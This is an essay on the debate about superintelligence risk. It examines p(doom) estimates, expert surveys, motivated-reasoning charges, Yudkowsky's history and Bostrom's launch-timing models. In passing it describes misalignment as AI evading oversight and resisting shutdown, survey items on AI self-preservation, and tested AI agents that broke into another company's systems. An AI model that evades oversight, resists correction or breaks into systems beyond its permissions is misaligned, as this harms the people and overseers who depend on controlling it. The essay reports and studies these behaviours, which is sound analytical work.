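# Hope, fear and motivated reasoning in the debate about superintelligence risk

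## What is being asked about people who take superintelligence risk seriously?

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that far exceeds the best humans in practically every kind of thinking, from mathematics to persuasion. Nobody has built it, but several very rich companies are trying to. Many of their own staff, along with some well-known academics, think there is a real chance that building it would kill everyone on Earth. Other people who know the technology just as well think this is nonsense. Besides arguing about the technology, the two sides argue about why people believe or dismiss this risk, and whether their reasons have much to do with evidence.

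The word "superintelligence" is used loosely. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* uses it to mean a still-theoretical AI agent smarter than the sharpest human minds. In *Will AI Kill You?*, the journalist Jesse Singal admits that superintelligence has no precise definition but adds that we seem to be approaching it anyway. Many writers prefer to talk about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually sets the lower bar of matching people across a wide range of tasks.

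Transformative AI means AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did, for good or ill. A system could do that without being superintelligent, if it cheaply did most of the work that offices and laboratories now pay people to do. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made a similar point in September 2026 when he wrote that an AI only has to surpass people at enough things, not at everything, to become very useful or very dangerous.

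An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The Black Death may have killed a third of Europe, but it does not qualify, because Europe recovered.

Researchers have imagined several ways AI could bring such a thing about, and Gulf News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* collects the best known. People might use AI to design a pathogen, or AI might help start a nuclear war. The scenario most specific to superintelligence is misalignment, in which AI systems act without human authorization and evade human oversight. The worry is that training can make a system very capable without making it pursue the goals its developers intended. Such a system would have a reason, even without malice, to stop people from correcting it or switching it off. Stephen Hawking compared humanity's position to that of ants whose hill lies in a valley that an engineer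 plans to flood for a dam.

A person's p(doom) is the probability they assign to AI causing an existential catastrophe. The term began as shorthand among AI researchers and the rationalists, a largely online movement devoted to clearer thinking. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Severin Field, 2025) cites estimates as far apart as 99%, from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, and effectively zero, from Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist.

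These numbers are harder to compare than they look, because people attach them to different events. Paul Christiano, a veteran AI safety researcher, said in 2023 that he put about 50% on humanity irreversibly spoiling its future within ten years of building powerful AI, but only about 20% on AI taking over. One person can also have two figures for the same event. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work that underlies today's AI, said in 2024 that his own impression was above 50% but his all-things-considered estimate was 10 to 20%. Some critics reject the figures altogether. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* describes the risk as completely unquantifiable and the percentages as guesswork that looks like mathematics. That seems a fair warning against treating the figures as precise, but it doesn't settle whether to worry, since people have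 to act on many risks that nobody can measure.

### Three questions and four positions

Public discussion of AI tends to merge three questions: whether AI will transform the world, whether the result would be good or bad, and what anyone should do about it. The first tends to be left out. In *Making AI Inevitable*, the political scientists Fisher and Severini (2025) point out that it is less visible than the question of benefit or harm, even though it comes logically first. They give the example of a short statement published in May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, which put the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. Less than two weeks later, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, urged the world to take the scientists' warnings seriously and proposed steps toward global governance. Fisher and Severini object that he treated the statement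 as the view of experts in general, when many experts doubt that AI of the relevant kind is coming at all.

Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. In a comment on *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, a post by the skeptical computer scientist Cal Newport, a safety researcher agreed that superintelligence will not arrive within the next five years and that large language models (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT) are not part of the path to it, but "strenuously" denied that this was a reason not to talk about it. A danger thirty years away can still deserve work now if the work will take that long.

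Whether the result would be good or bad is also partly a question of values. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training a system by reward), said in 2023 that AI "could displace us from existence" and that "we should not resist succession". Plenty of people who worry about AI would agree that it could displace us, but they disagree with Sutton about whether that would be bad.

With the three questions apart, it is easier to see where people stand.

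Evan Hubinger leads alignment science, the work of getting AI to pursue what people intend, at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. He expects AI to transform the world, and he fears that transformation. In September 2026 he put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. He is one of the concerned, meaning people who think existential catastrophe from AI is likely enough to deserve serious effort now. Someone can think we will very probably be fine and still be one of the concerned, because a one-in-ten chance of everyone dying is a large risk. Being concerned also doesn't settle what to do. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher with much the same fears, had just resigned, while Hubinger stayed.

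Like Hubinger, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen expects AI to transform the world, and he expects the result to be splendid. He wrote in 2023 that slowing AI down would lead to deaths that AI could have prevented, which he called a form of murder. He is an accelerationist, someone who expects AI to be transformative and wants it sooner because they believe the benefits outweigh the risks. Fisher and Severini put his outlook and Hubinger's in a single camp, the "transformationalists", and I think outsiders are right to find the resemblance striking.

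Skeptics such as LeCun think the risk of existential catastrophe is very small, very distant or badly framed, whatever they think of other harms from AI. They disagree about how transformative AI will be. LeCun's case does not depend on superintelligence being impossible. He argues that such machines would have no intrinsic desire to preserve themselves, and he has called extinction by AI less likely than extinction by asteroid. Other skeptics doubt the transformation itself. *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They’re selling a worldview* describes their view alongside its rival. They see AI as a normal technology that will be a big deal in the way that electricity and the internet were, and they think society will adapt, given safety research and the right regulation.

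Critics who care mainly about present harms count as skeptics too, since they think the risk is badly framed, but their aims are quite different from Andreessen's. An essay in the magazine Prospect lists their complaints about stolen intellectual property, lost jobs, the energy data centres use, and the power that a few companies are amassing. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, warns in the essay that if we build regulation around "a future fantasy" we "lose sight of where the real power lies". He and many people worried about superintelligence would regulate AI now, but they disagree about which dangers the rules should address.

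Some people don't fit neatly into these categories. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, thinks Coxon exaggerated what AI is likely to do soon. But in Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus*, he also calls Coxon's account of the thinking inside the companies disconcerting and plausible.

### What "driven by" can mean

The claim that fear, money or hope drives someone's view of AI can mean at least three things. It can refer to the reasons the person gives for the view, the aim of the person's actions, including speaking up, or a cause of the view that has nothing to do with whether the view is true.

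Nadia, an invented example, is a software engineer who thinks superintelligence has a one-in-five chance of killing everyone. Her reason is that companies know how to make AI systems capable but cannot reliably choose what the systems will pursue. Her aims in speaking at a rally next week are to help bring about a law that limits the largest training runs and to improve her chances of a paid job with the group that organizes the rally. One cause of her belief is loneliness. Two years ago she moved to a city where she knew nobody and joined a reading group whose members all took the danger for granted, and agreeing with them was the easiest way to keep their company. This cause has nothing to do with whether the belief is true, because it would have led her just as easily to believe that AI was harmless if the group had been sure of that.

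If the job goes to someone else, Nadia loses an aim, but her belief and her argument stay the same. If an expert refutes her argument and she goes on believing, the reading group seems to have sustained her belief all along. If she falls out with the group, checks the argument for herself and still finds it sound, loneliness explains how she first met the belief but no longer explains why she holds it. In every case, somebody would have to examine the companies' systems, rather than her biography, to learn whether companies can in fact choose what those systems pursue.

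Unlike loneliness, some causes of belief are connected with the truth, such as reading a good argument or watching an AI system break out of a test. People are happy to cite these causes as reasons because of that connection.

Real accusations mix the three meanings. Fisher and Severini report that Hinton attributed the difference between optimists and pessimists about technology to disposition and mood, and his own concern to being "mildly depressed", which is a claim about causes. They also quote Andreessen, who divides the pessimists into "naive ideologues" and "self-interested opportunists". He says the opportunists are chief executives who would make more money if regulation shut out their competitors, so that charge is about their aims.

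Hope and fear can enter the debate in several ways. A person may fear AI because of an argument, campaign to prevent what he fears, or have an anxious temperament that would have led him to dread something in any decade. Motivated reasoning, the mostly unconscious tendency to reach conclusions one has reason to want, concerns what causes a belief. Someone who does it is not lying, so showing that a person is sincere answers the charge of salesmanship but not the charge of motivated reasoning.

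### The warnings of September 2026

All this became a public matter in the second week of September 2026. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had already broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, and more than 1,300 people who work at AI companies had signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace the most advanced AI work. Then Coxon announced his resignation in a post that, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, drew more than 125 million views. Hubinger backed him, and so did Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, whose reply appears in LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'*. The claims were years old, as the essay in Prospect observes, but they were now reaching a new audience.

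Coxon seems to have expected to be accused of marketing, because his post included the sentence "This is not a marketing stunt." Much of the response was about whether it was one. Talking Points Memo describes left-leaning critics of AI whose reflex was to say that the companies were just trying to scare people. Paris Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, argued that predictions of disaster generate press and impress investors. According to Big Technology, only two opinions were getting attention: that AI has a good chance of killing us all, and that saying so is marketing.

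The critics made different charges, though. Richard Seymour does not doubt that Coxon and Hubinger believe what they say, despite the headline of his Jacobin article, *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). Michael Serazio, in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026), thinks the warnings help to sell the technology "intentional or not". That effect need not be anyone's motive, since even a true warning from a person with nothing to gain could raise the value of a company. Newport instead tried to explain where the warnings come from. In a newspaper column that Singal discusses, he wrote that rationalists have always talked about AI in apocalyptic terms, so hearing such talk from people in those circles is no sign that they have seen evidence the rest of us lack.

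The same kind of suspicion can apply to people who are calmer about the risk. Newport contrasted the rationalists with calmer figures such as Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. Singal replied that it is silly to treat Huang as unbiased, since he has more reasons than anyone to oppose a panic about AI.

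## Which beliefs separate the concerned from the skeptics?

Before we can explain a person's belief by a motive, we need to know which belief we are explaining, and we can't learn that from their p(doom). Suppose Ana and Ben both put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at one in a thousand. Ana is certain that superintelligence is coming, but thinks there is only a one-in-a-thousand chance that it ends in disaster. Ben thinks superintelligence would be as likely as not to kill us all, but sees only a one-in-500 chance that anyone will ever build it. Both are skeptics, but about different claims. If a breakthrough made superintelligence look imminent, Ana's estimate would stay the same, while Ben's would rise to nearly one in two and he would become one of the most frightened people in the debate.

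### Doubts about the technology

Fisher and Severini think people in the debate neglect Ben's kind of doubt because they skip the question of whether AGI will transform society at all. Someone who thinks AGI is unachievable doesn't need an opinion on whether it would treat us well.

In their account, the people who expect a transformation share a view of history as well as a forecast. In the early twentieth century, the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal extraction and predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In 1983, the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge declared that a technological singularity, a point at which progress becomes almost vertical, was inevitable. Ten years later he gave his reasons: technology keeps accelerating, superintelligent machines could set off an explosion of further intelligence,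 and people will do anything to get there first. The inventor Ray Kurzweil accepts the objection that every technology eventually levels off, but he thinks one with steeper growth always takes over, so the overall curve keeps climbing.

Fisher and Severini call this confident view strong transformationalism. They attribute a weaker version to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who thinks the transformation is likely if current trends continue and superintelligence is technically feasible. Skeptics disagree with both views about whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict technology, and what shape progress takes in the long run. Detailed knowledge of today's AI can't show for certain what AGI would be like, so Fisher and Severini want the debate to include other kinds of experts.

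Their study is conceptual and has no sample of experts, so it can't be used to estimate how many experts think as Ben does. They also argue mainly against the claim that the transformation is inevitable, which is stronger than the concerned need. They are right that anyone who makes that claim has a great deal to prove, but a person who gives superintelligence a one-in-three chance this century, and thinks it would be very dangerous, already has plenty to worry about. Calling the disagreement philosophical may also make it sound more permanent than it is, because everyone will eventually find out whether progress levels off in the next ten years.

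### Tools and agents

Field surveyed experts by email. The survey reached 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, and about one in ten replied. The final sample was 111 people, roughly two-thirds of them academics. They rated nine statements on a five-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement. Field based the statements on objections that AI researchers had raised in 42 earlier interviews. Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

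The answers fell into two clusters, which Field calls the views of AI as a "controllable tool" and as an "uncontrollable agent". People with the first view tended to agree that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own, that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, and that talk of catastrophe is overblown. They also wanted AGI sooner. People with the second view expected advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and they wanted researchers to take catastrophic risks seriously.

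In the whole sample, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate such risks. At least a fifth must therefore have agreed with both statements. The two are consistent, since a risk can be smaller than people generally say and still deserve attention.

Field also compared professions. Safety researchers differed most from the rest on whether people overstate catastrophic risks, with their agreement averaging 1.57 out of 5 against 3.27 for academics. The gap was nearly as wide on whether we can always turn AIs off (1.29 against 2.93), but much smaller on whether drives for self-preservation will emerge (3.71 against 3.35). Many academics seem more willing to believe that an AI might try to keep itself running than that it would succeed. The two groups also differed about the technology. Safety researchers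 were less inclined to say that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about (1.86 against 3.18), and more inclined to think that existing methods could produce it (3.57 against 2.40).

These comparisons are based on very few people. Every average for the safety researchers is a multiple of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them rated the statements. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the fellowship programme that paid for the survey.

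Field suggests that some skepticism may come from not knowing the safety research rather than from disagreeing with it. The survey asked how well people knew certain terms from the safety literature, such as instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will tend to pursue the same sub-goals, including their own survival. Only 21% knew this term well or fairly well (Field's abstract wrongly gives this as the share who had heard of it), and 63% had at most heard the name. The less familiar people were with it, the more they tended to think that others overstate catastrophic risks. The pattern was similar for "scalable oversight", meaning methods for supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people. Among those who knew that term, 15% thought we can always just turn an AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

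That may be so, but other explanations fit the correlation equally well. Reading about instrumental convergence may make people worry, or people who already worry may go and read about it. A third factor could also cause both the knowledge and the worry. For example, a student who makes friends with people working on AI safety will pick up their vocabulary along with their fears, much as the invented engineer Nadia took over the beliefs of her reading group. People who can define "succussion", the vigorous shaking used to prepare homeopathic remedies, probably trust homeopathy more than other people do, yet nobody concludes that its critics just need to read more about it. AI safety research may deserve much more respect than homeopathy, but we would see this kind of correlation whether or not it did.

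The most concerned people in Field's sample were slightly less familiar with concepts from ordinary machine learning, so a skeptic could argue with as much justification that concern comes from not knowing how these systems work. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overblown is also weak, at −0.23, so familiarity statistically accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that belief.

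Field ran a small experiment that bears on whether unfamiliarity causes skepticism or the reverse. Each participant read one of four short texts, assigned at random. Three were warnings about AI or other technologies, and the fourth was a magazine article about AI that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. If unfamiliarity keeps people skeptical, the warnings should have raised concern more than the article did. Concern rose a little overall, but by too little to rule out chance, and even a vivid account of the near future had much the same effect as the article. The experiment doesn't support Field's explanation, but the explanation could still be right, because five minutes of reading is a poor substitute for knowing a literature and only 87 people got beyond that stage.

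### Causes, forecasts and values

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) analyzed arguments that people had made in their own words, whereas Field's participants could only react to statements written by someone else. The arguments came from the April 2018 to March 2026 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, whose interviews often run for two or three hours. Two language models, one from DeepSeek and one from Anthropic, independently summarized what each guest had said about AI's risks, then broke each summary down into conclusions and their premises. At each stage, a third model, from OpenAI, compared the two versions with the source and settled on a final one. Where an argument made sense only with an unspoken premise, the models supplied it. This produced 1,943 conclusions, typically with about five premises each.

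In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak and colleagues sort the premises into five kinds: causal, forecast, factual, evaluative and definitional. Much of LeCun's case is causal. He says breakthroughs will spread through the industry quickly, keeping any one actor from gaining a lasting advantage. He adds a factual premise, that countermeasures have followed technological breakthroughs throughout history. Yampolskiy forecasts that AI systems will go on improving and will eventually modify themselves, and he points out that nobody gets a second chance after an existential catastrophe. Both men regard human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will advance gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a serious failure.

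On existential risk, the podcast yielded 87 optimistic conclusions and 106 pessimistic ones. The models compared each optimistic conclusion with each pessimistic one, leaving out pairs from the same speaker, and judged that the two contradicted each other in 82% of the 9,182 pairs. They then looked for the premises at which each contradictory pair parted. Some disagreements would vanish if the speakers settled a deeper one, and Koçak and colleagues call the deeper ones roots. For existential risk the shares came out as follows, with the definitional row worked out here by subtraction:

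| Kind of premise | What it asserts | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | One thing leads to another | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | Something will happen | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Factual | Something is or was the case | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Evaluative | Something is good or bad | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| Definitional | What counts as something | 5.5% | 4.1% |

About two-thirds of the root disagreements were about cause and effect or the future, and only one in nine was about values. Guests stated many facts but disagreed about them much less often than one would expect from how many they stated.

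Ten of the podcast's guests argued, like Ben, that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence. Others argued, more like Ana, that AI will lack the drives that would make it dangerous because engineers rather than evolution design it. On the pessimistic side, twelve guests argued that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals that have no place for humans.

The method can detect disagreements about values, although it may miss some because people often leave their values unsaid. It found some when the subject was AI companions. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the companion app Replika, said such systems can reduce loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman did not dispute that in his own interview, but he said contact with real people is preferable. Values and definitions seemed to play a larger part in that debate, although the sample was too small to rule out chance.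 The Forecasting Research Institute, which had concerned and skeptical forecasters work together for months, also traced their disagreement over existential risk mainly to forecasts and causes.

The earlier version of the podcast study claimed that the dispute over existential risk involves no significant disagreement on moral values. The newer figures support the weaker claim that differences over values exist but are seldom the main disagreement. Even that depends on language models having correctly identified where two arguments diverge. The human check that Koçak and colleagues describe covered an earlier step, the extraction of arguments. Two doctoral students accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation, which is good evidence that the models can lay out what someone said. The results also depend on who gets invited and what they will say to a large audience. A guest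 who privately shared Sutton's view that we should not resist succession by AI might well keep quiet about it.

Koçak and colleagues studied the reasoning that people express, and they acknowledge that it may differ from the reasoning that produced those people's opinions. This is the study's most important limit for questions about motive. A guest who feared AI because of his temperament would still offer a chain of causes and forecasts when Fridman asked him why.

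### What thousands of researchers told AI Impacts

Podcast guests tend to be prominent people with public positions to defend, but the research group AI Impacts has polled ordinary AI researchers on and off since 2016. Its 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), covered 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. In that survey, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones if machines came to outperform people at every task. Yet 48% of these net optimists, or about a third of all respondents, gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction. Among the net pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good outcomes.

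Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes headlines in January 2024 announcing that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. But 5% was the median answer to a question that also covered "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", which people might survive. The mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), so a minority must have given much higher figures.

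AI Impacts published the next round of its survey in September 2026, during the argument over Coxon, but the answers date from December 2024, long before the agents that broke into Hugging Face existed. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, gives the main results. The median answer to the question about extinction or disempowerment had doubled to 10%, while the mean had risen only to 18.3%. The doubling probably exaggerates the change, since people tend to answer such questions in round numbers, and a modest shift in opinion can move the median from 5% to 10%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of researchers gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

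Researchers had also come to expect powerful AI sooner. In 2016 they gave even odds that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061. By 2023 that date had moved to 2047, and AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) confirms that the questions had barely changed. In the answers from December 2024 it was 2042. But when AI Impacts asked in the same round when machines could take over every occupation, the date was 2098. A machine that beats people at every task could presumably do every job, so the 56-year gap is hard to explain, and AI Impacts does not claim to understand it fully. Many researchers may have no firm view of when AI will transform the world, in which case their answers would depend heavily on how the question is worded.

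A high estimate of the risk does not always come with great worry. In the AI Impacts survey, 83% of researchers said that AI making false information easier to spread was a substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, while 46% said the same of powerful AI with badly chosen goals. Portfolio also cites a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which 3% named existential risk as their main concern. On policy, 72% in the AI Impacts survey wanted more safety research, but respondents disagreed about the pace of development. When asked which pace would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose a faster one, 34% a slower one, and 29% the current one.

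Only about 10% of the 19,874 people whom AI Impacts invited replied, and the analysis covers 1,580 of them. People with strong feelings about AI may have been more likely to answer. A public event at Harvard shows how much self-selection can matter. The organizers asked the audience a slightly altered version of the 2023 question beforehand, and the median answer was between 40% and 60%.

AI Impacts also thinks it reached too few researchers at the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* covers a series of interviews with twelve current and former employees of those companies. One, Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compares humanity's odds to a coin toss. But Palisade Research, the nonprofit behind the series, found the interviewees through its own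 contacts and admits they are not representative.

### How far expecting a transformation goes

Most experts who study AI expect it to matter a great deal. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the median expert on a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute surveys regularly thinks AI will be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040. That sounds like less than a second industrial revolution. People who see AI as a normal technology, on a par with electricity, could agree with this forecast without becoming more afraid.

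A more specific expectation, that AI will take over the work of AI researchers and so speed up its own improvement, is more closely tied to concern. Field interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), and 20 of them placed this among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The interviewees broadly agreed that AI agents would get better at coding, then at mathematics, and eventually at developing AI, but they disagreed about what would happen after that. They worried most often that power would become concentrated and that progress would accelerate out of public view, which is different from fearing that everyone will die.

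People can hold this expectation and still be optimistic. In early October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 48.5% of them expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run. About 64% found it at least somewhat plausible that an AI able to improve itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, so some of them must have held both opinions. A small poll by a media outlet is weak evidence on its own, but this one fits what AI Impacts found among thousands of researchers.

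A person almost has to believe superintelligence has a real chance of arriving to fear it. That belief separates the concerned from skeptics like Ben, but not from Ana or from LeCun, whose argument allows that superintelligence is possible, and least of all from Andreessen, who is counting on a transformation. These three reject the further belief that we might permanently lose control of such a system. A survey could show how many skeptics are of each kind by asking separately how likely superintelligence is and how likely a catastrophe would be if it came. The difference also matters for accusations about motive. Andreessen and Hubinger both expect AI to become enormously powerful, so if money is distorting Andreessen's judgment about the danger, it is probably distorting his beliefs about control.

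## Are the concerned moved by hope of a transformed future or by fear of catastrophe?

Anyone who expects superintelligence has something to hope for and something to fear, and either can motivate them to work against the danger. One campaigner may want her children to grow up. Another may long for a future in which nobody ages and civilization spreads through the galaxy, and may mind extinction mainly because it would prevent that future. They would sign the same petition and could hold identical beliefs about AI, but they have different aims.

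Critics often suspect that people concerned about superintelligence care more about humanity's future in the galaxy than about children alive today. New Statesman (2025) reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a worldwide ban on advanced AI. The reviewer finds one complaint throughout Yudkowsky's work, that "people die, therefore the world is not good", and thinks Yudkowsky values life mainly as a means of keeping score. That judgment is unkind, but it has some basis in history, because some of the people who did most to spread the fear of superintelligence at first wanted it as soon as possible.

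### From a plan to build it to a call for a ban

In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, an early message to a mailing list, Yudkowsky described reading a sentence by Vernor Vinge about a point in history after which the world will pass beyond our understanding. He first thought that Vinge was right, and then thought, "I now know how I will be spending the rest of my life."

In *The Plan to Singularity* (2000), Yudkowsky proposed to build an AI that would redesign itself until it surpassed people, by 2010 and preferably by 2005. He already feared extinction, but he expected it to come from nanotechnology. He thought a war fought with machines built at the scale of molecules could wipe out humanity unless AI arrived first. Hope and fear both gave him a reason to hurry. He wanted his allies to be ready to fight or evade any regulation of AI, and he considered moving the project to Australia or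 even China if American law obstructed it.

In *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky (2000) hoped for "the true Utopia", with endless growth for every human being and life that never has to stop. In the same document, he conceded that superintelligences might have no particular reason to be fond of us and might break us up for spare atoms, and that they might then be right and we might be wrong. He had therefore thought of the danger he now warns about while he was still working to bring superintelligence into existence.

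Yudkowsky later tried to explain how he could have done this in *Raised in Technophilia* (2008). He grew up with a picture of history in which scientists and engineers had made life better while frightened people opposed vaccines and steam engines. Anyone who mentioned the risks of technology sounded to him like someone trying to strangle it. In 1997 or 1998, an argument about nanotechnology made him notice that the survival of intelligent life was at stake. He told himself that he must have been too attached to the benefits he expected, and must have flinched from the thought of extinction. Then he went on pursuing AI at full speed, as he had already planned, but now his reason was to develop AI before nanotechnology arrived.

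*The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008) dates the real change to late 2002, when Yudkowsky worked out what his 1997 AI proposals would have done if anyone had carried them out. Until then he had assumed that if humanity lasted long enough, superintelligence would arrive and would be too smart to go wrong. He now realized that "Nature was allowed to kill me", however good his arguments for taking the risk, and decided that he should not proceed until he knew it was safe.

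He wrote this account of his own thinking about six years after the event, as a lesson in clear reasoning, so he may have tidied it somewhat. The documents from 2000 do support the less flattering half of it. If he is right about himself, hope delayed his fear, because he wanted the future too much to take seriously the possibility of losing it. That would count against the view that utopian longing made him expect doom, though the longing may still help explain why he took the prospect so hard once he did expect it.

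The hope has also outlasted the change of mind. Yudkowsky and Soares say in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, an online supplement to their book, that humanity should build superintelligence someday, after taking the time to understand it far better. They look forward to a universe full of strange minds that treat one another well. In *Are you just pessimistic?*, they describe themselves as much more enthusiastic than the average person about many technologies, including nuclear power, genetic engineering and nanotechnology, which Yudkowsky had once thought the most likely cause of human extinction.

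### How a vast future argues for caution

Nick Bostrom came to the subject from a similar direction. A skeptical Irish Times column published after Jacob Coxon's resignation describes him as the figurehead of those warning about AI in the mid-2010s, and as a philosopher long associated with transhumanism. Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing and death. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which popularized the fear of misaligned AI, ends with the hope of "a compassionate and jubilant use of humanity's cosmic endowment".

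Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, had already worked out what such a hope implies. He starts from the thought that stars are burning with nobody to use their energy. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has roughly 10¹³ stars. He takes estimates that a civilization could use the energy of each star to perform 10⁴² computer operations a second, and that a human brain performs about 10¹⁷. On these figures, the supercluster could support 10³⁸ simulated human minds at a time. If each life lasts about a century, every century of delay in settling the supercluster means the loss of 10³⁸ possible lives, or about 10²⁹ a second.

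A smaller estimate leaves out simulated minds, which some readers may doubt could live a life. If each star could support ten billion biological humans, the supercluster would hold 10²³ of them, and each second of delay would still mean the loss of more than ten trillion possible lives.

Bostrom argues that reducing extinction risk matters far more than settling space sooner, even though a discovery that brought settlement forward by a single second would do more good than almost any charity. Galaxies last for billions of years, while nothing we do now is likely to change the date of settlement by more than a few decades. If the usable future lasts a billion years, a one-year delay loses a billionth of it, but an extra percentage point of extinction risk loses a hundredth of it on average. That percentage point is therefore as bad as a delay of ten million years, which Bostrom gives as a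 minimum. He concludes that someone who wants to maximize total well-being should make reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four".

The size of the future can make a tiny risk matter. Ana, the invented skeptic who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a thousand, could accept this argument without changing her estimate. She would then have to think that removing the risk was worth a million-year delay, and would probably stop being a skeptic. Some of the disagreement about whether AI risk deserves serious effort may come from differences over what is at stake, even among people who agree about the odds.

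The argument depends on counting people who will exist only if we bring them about. Bostrom says it would still hold if we valued things like friendship or beauty as well as happiness, and even if we discounted the distant future a little. But many people think that failing to create someone wrongs nobody. For them, extinction is terrible because of what it does to the people alive when it happens.

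### Counting only people now alive

Bostrom argued in 2003 that for people who care only about those now living, what matters most depends on whether any of them will benefit from the settling of space. If none will, extinction would cut short about six billion lives by an average of forty years each, which he considered a very large disaster but of the same general size as world poverty or disease. If some of us might live to enjoy a wonderful future there, we have a powerful reason to want it soon, because we could die of old age while waiting.

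In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) develops this remark into a series of models. He compares building superintelligence to risky heart surgery and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette. A patient who refuses the operation will still die, just less suddenly. Bostrom points out that without superintelligence, about 170,000 people die every day, and everyone else will eventually die too.

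His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. The average person has about forty years left. If superintelligence goes well, he supposes, medicine will keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. At such a 20-year-old's death rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy whenever (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is when *x* is below about 97%.

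The forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also gives the highest acceptable risk for a much smaller gain in lifespan, and for cases where life gets better as well as longer. The bottom row of this table applies the same formula to a future where people live no longer than they do now.

| Years left after a successful launch | Life no better | Life twice as good | Life ten times as good |
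|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |
| 40 | 0% | 50% | 90% |

In practice we could also wait while safety research makes a launch less dangerous. But about one person in forty dies during each year of waiting, so in Bostrom's model delay is worthwhile only while the risk is falling fast enough to make up for those deaths. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before superintelligence, *m*₁ the rate afterwards and *r* the rate at which research shrinks the risk. His formula for the best launch date implies that we should stop waiting once the chance of catastrophe has fallen to

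(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*).

If research removes a tenth of the remaining risk every year, the highest risk at which we should launch is about 19%. We should then wait 9.4 years if the risk starts at 50% and eight months if it starts at 20%, but launch at once if it starts at 5%. Most people would be shocked to hear that we should launch a system with nearly a one-in-five chance of killing everyone. If research halved the risk every year, the highest acceptable risk would drop to about 3%.

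Bostrom's more elaborate models change the dates but not the general picture. People who value distant benefits less than near ones should wait somewhat longer. The old and the sick have more to gain from haste than the young and healthy. Bostrom sums up his view of when to pause as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that the best time is usually after researchers have built a system capable of AGI but before they release it widely, because they can then run safety tests on the system itself.

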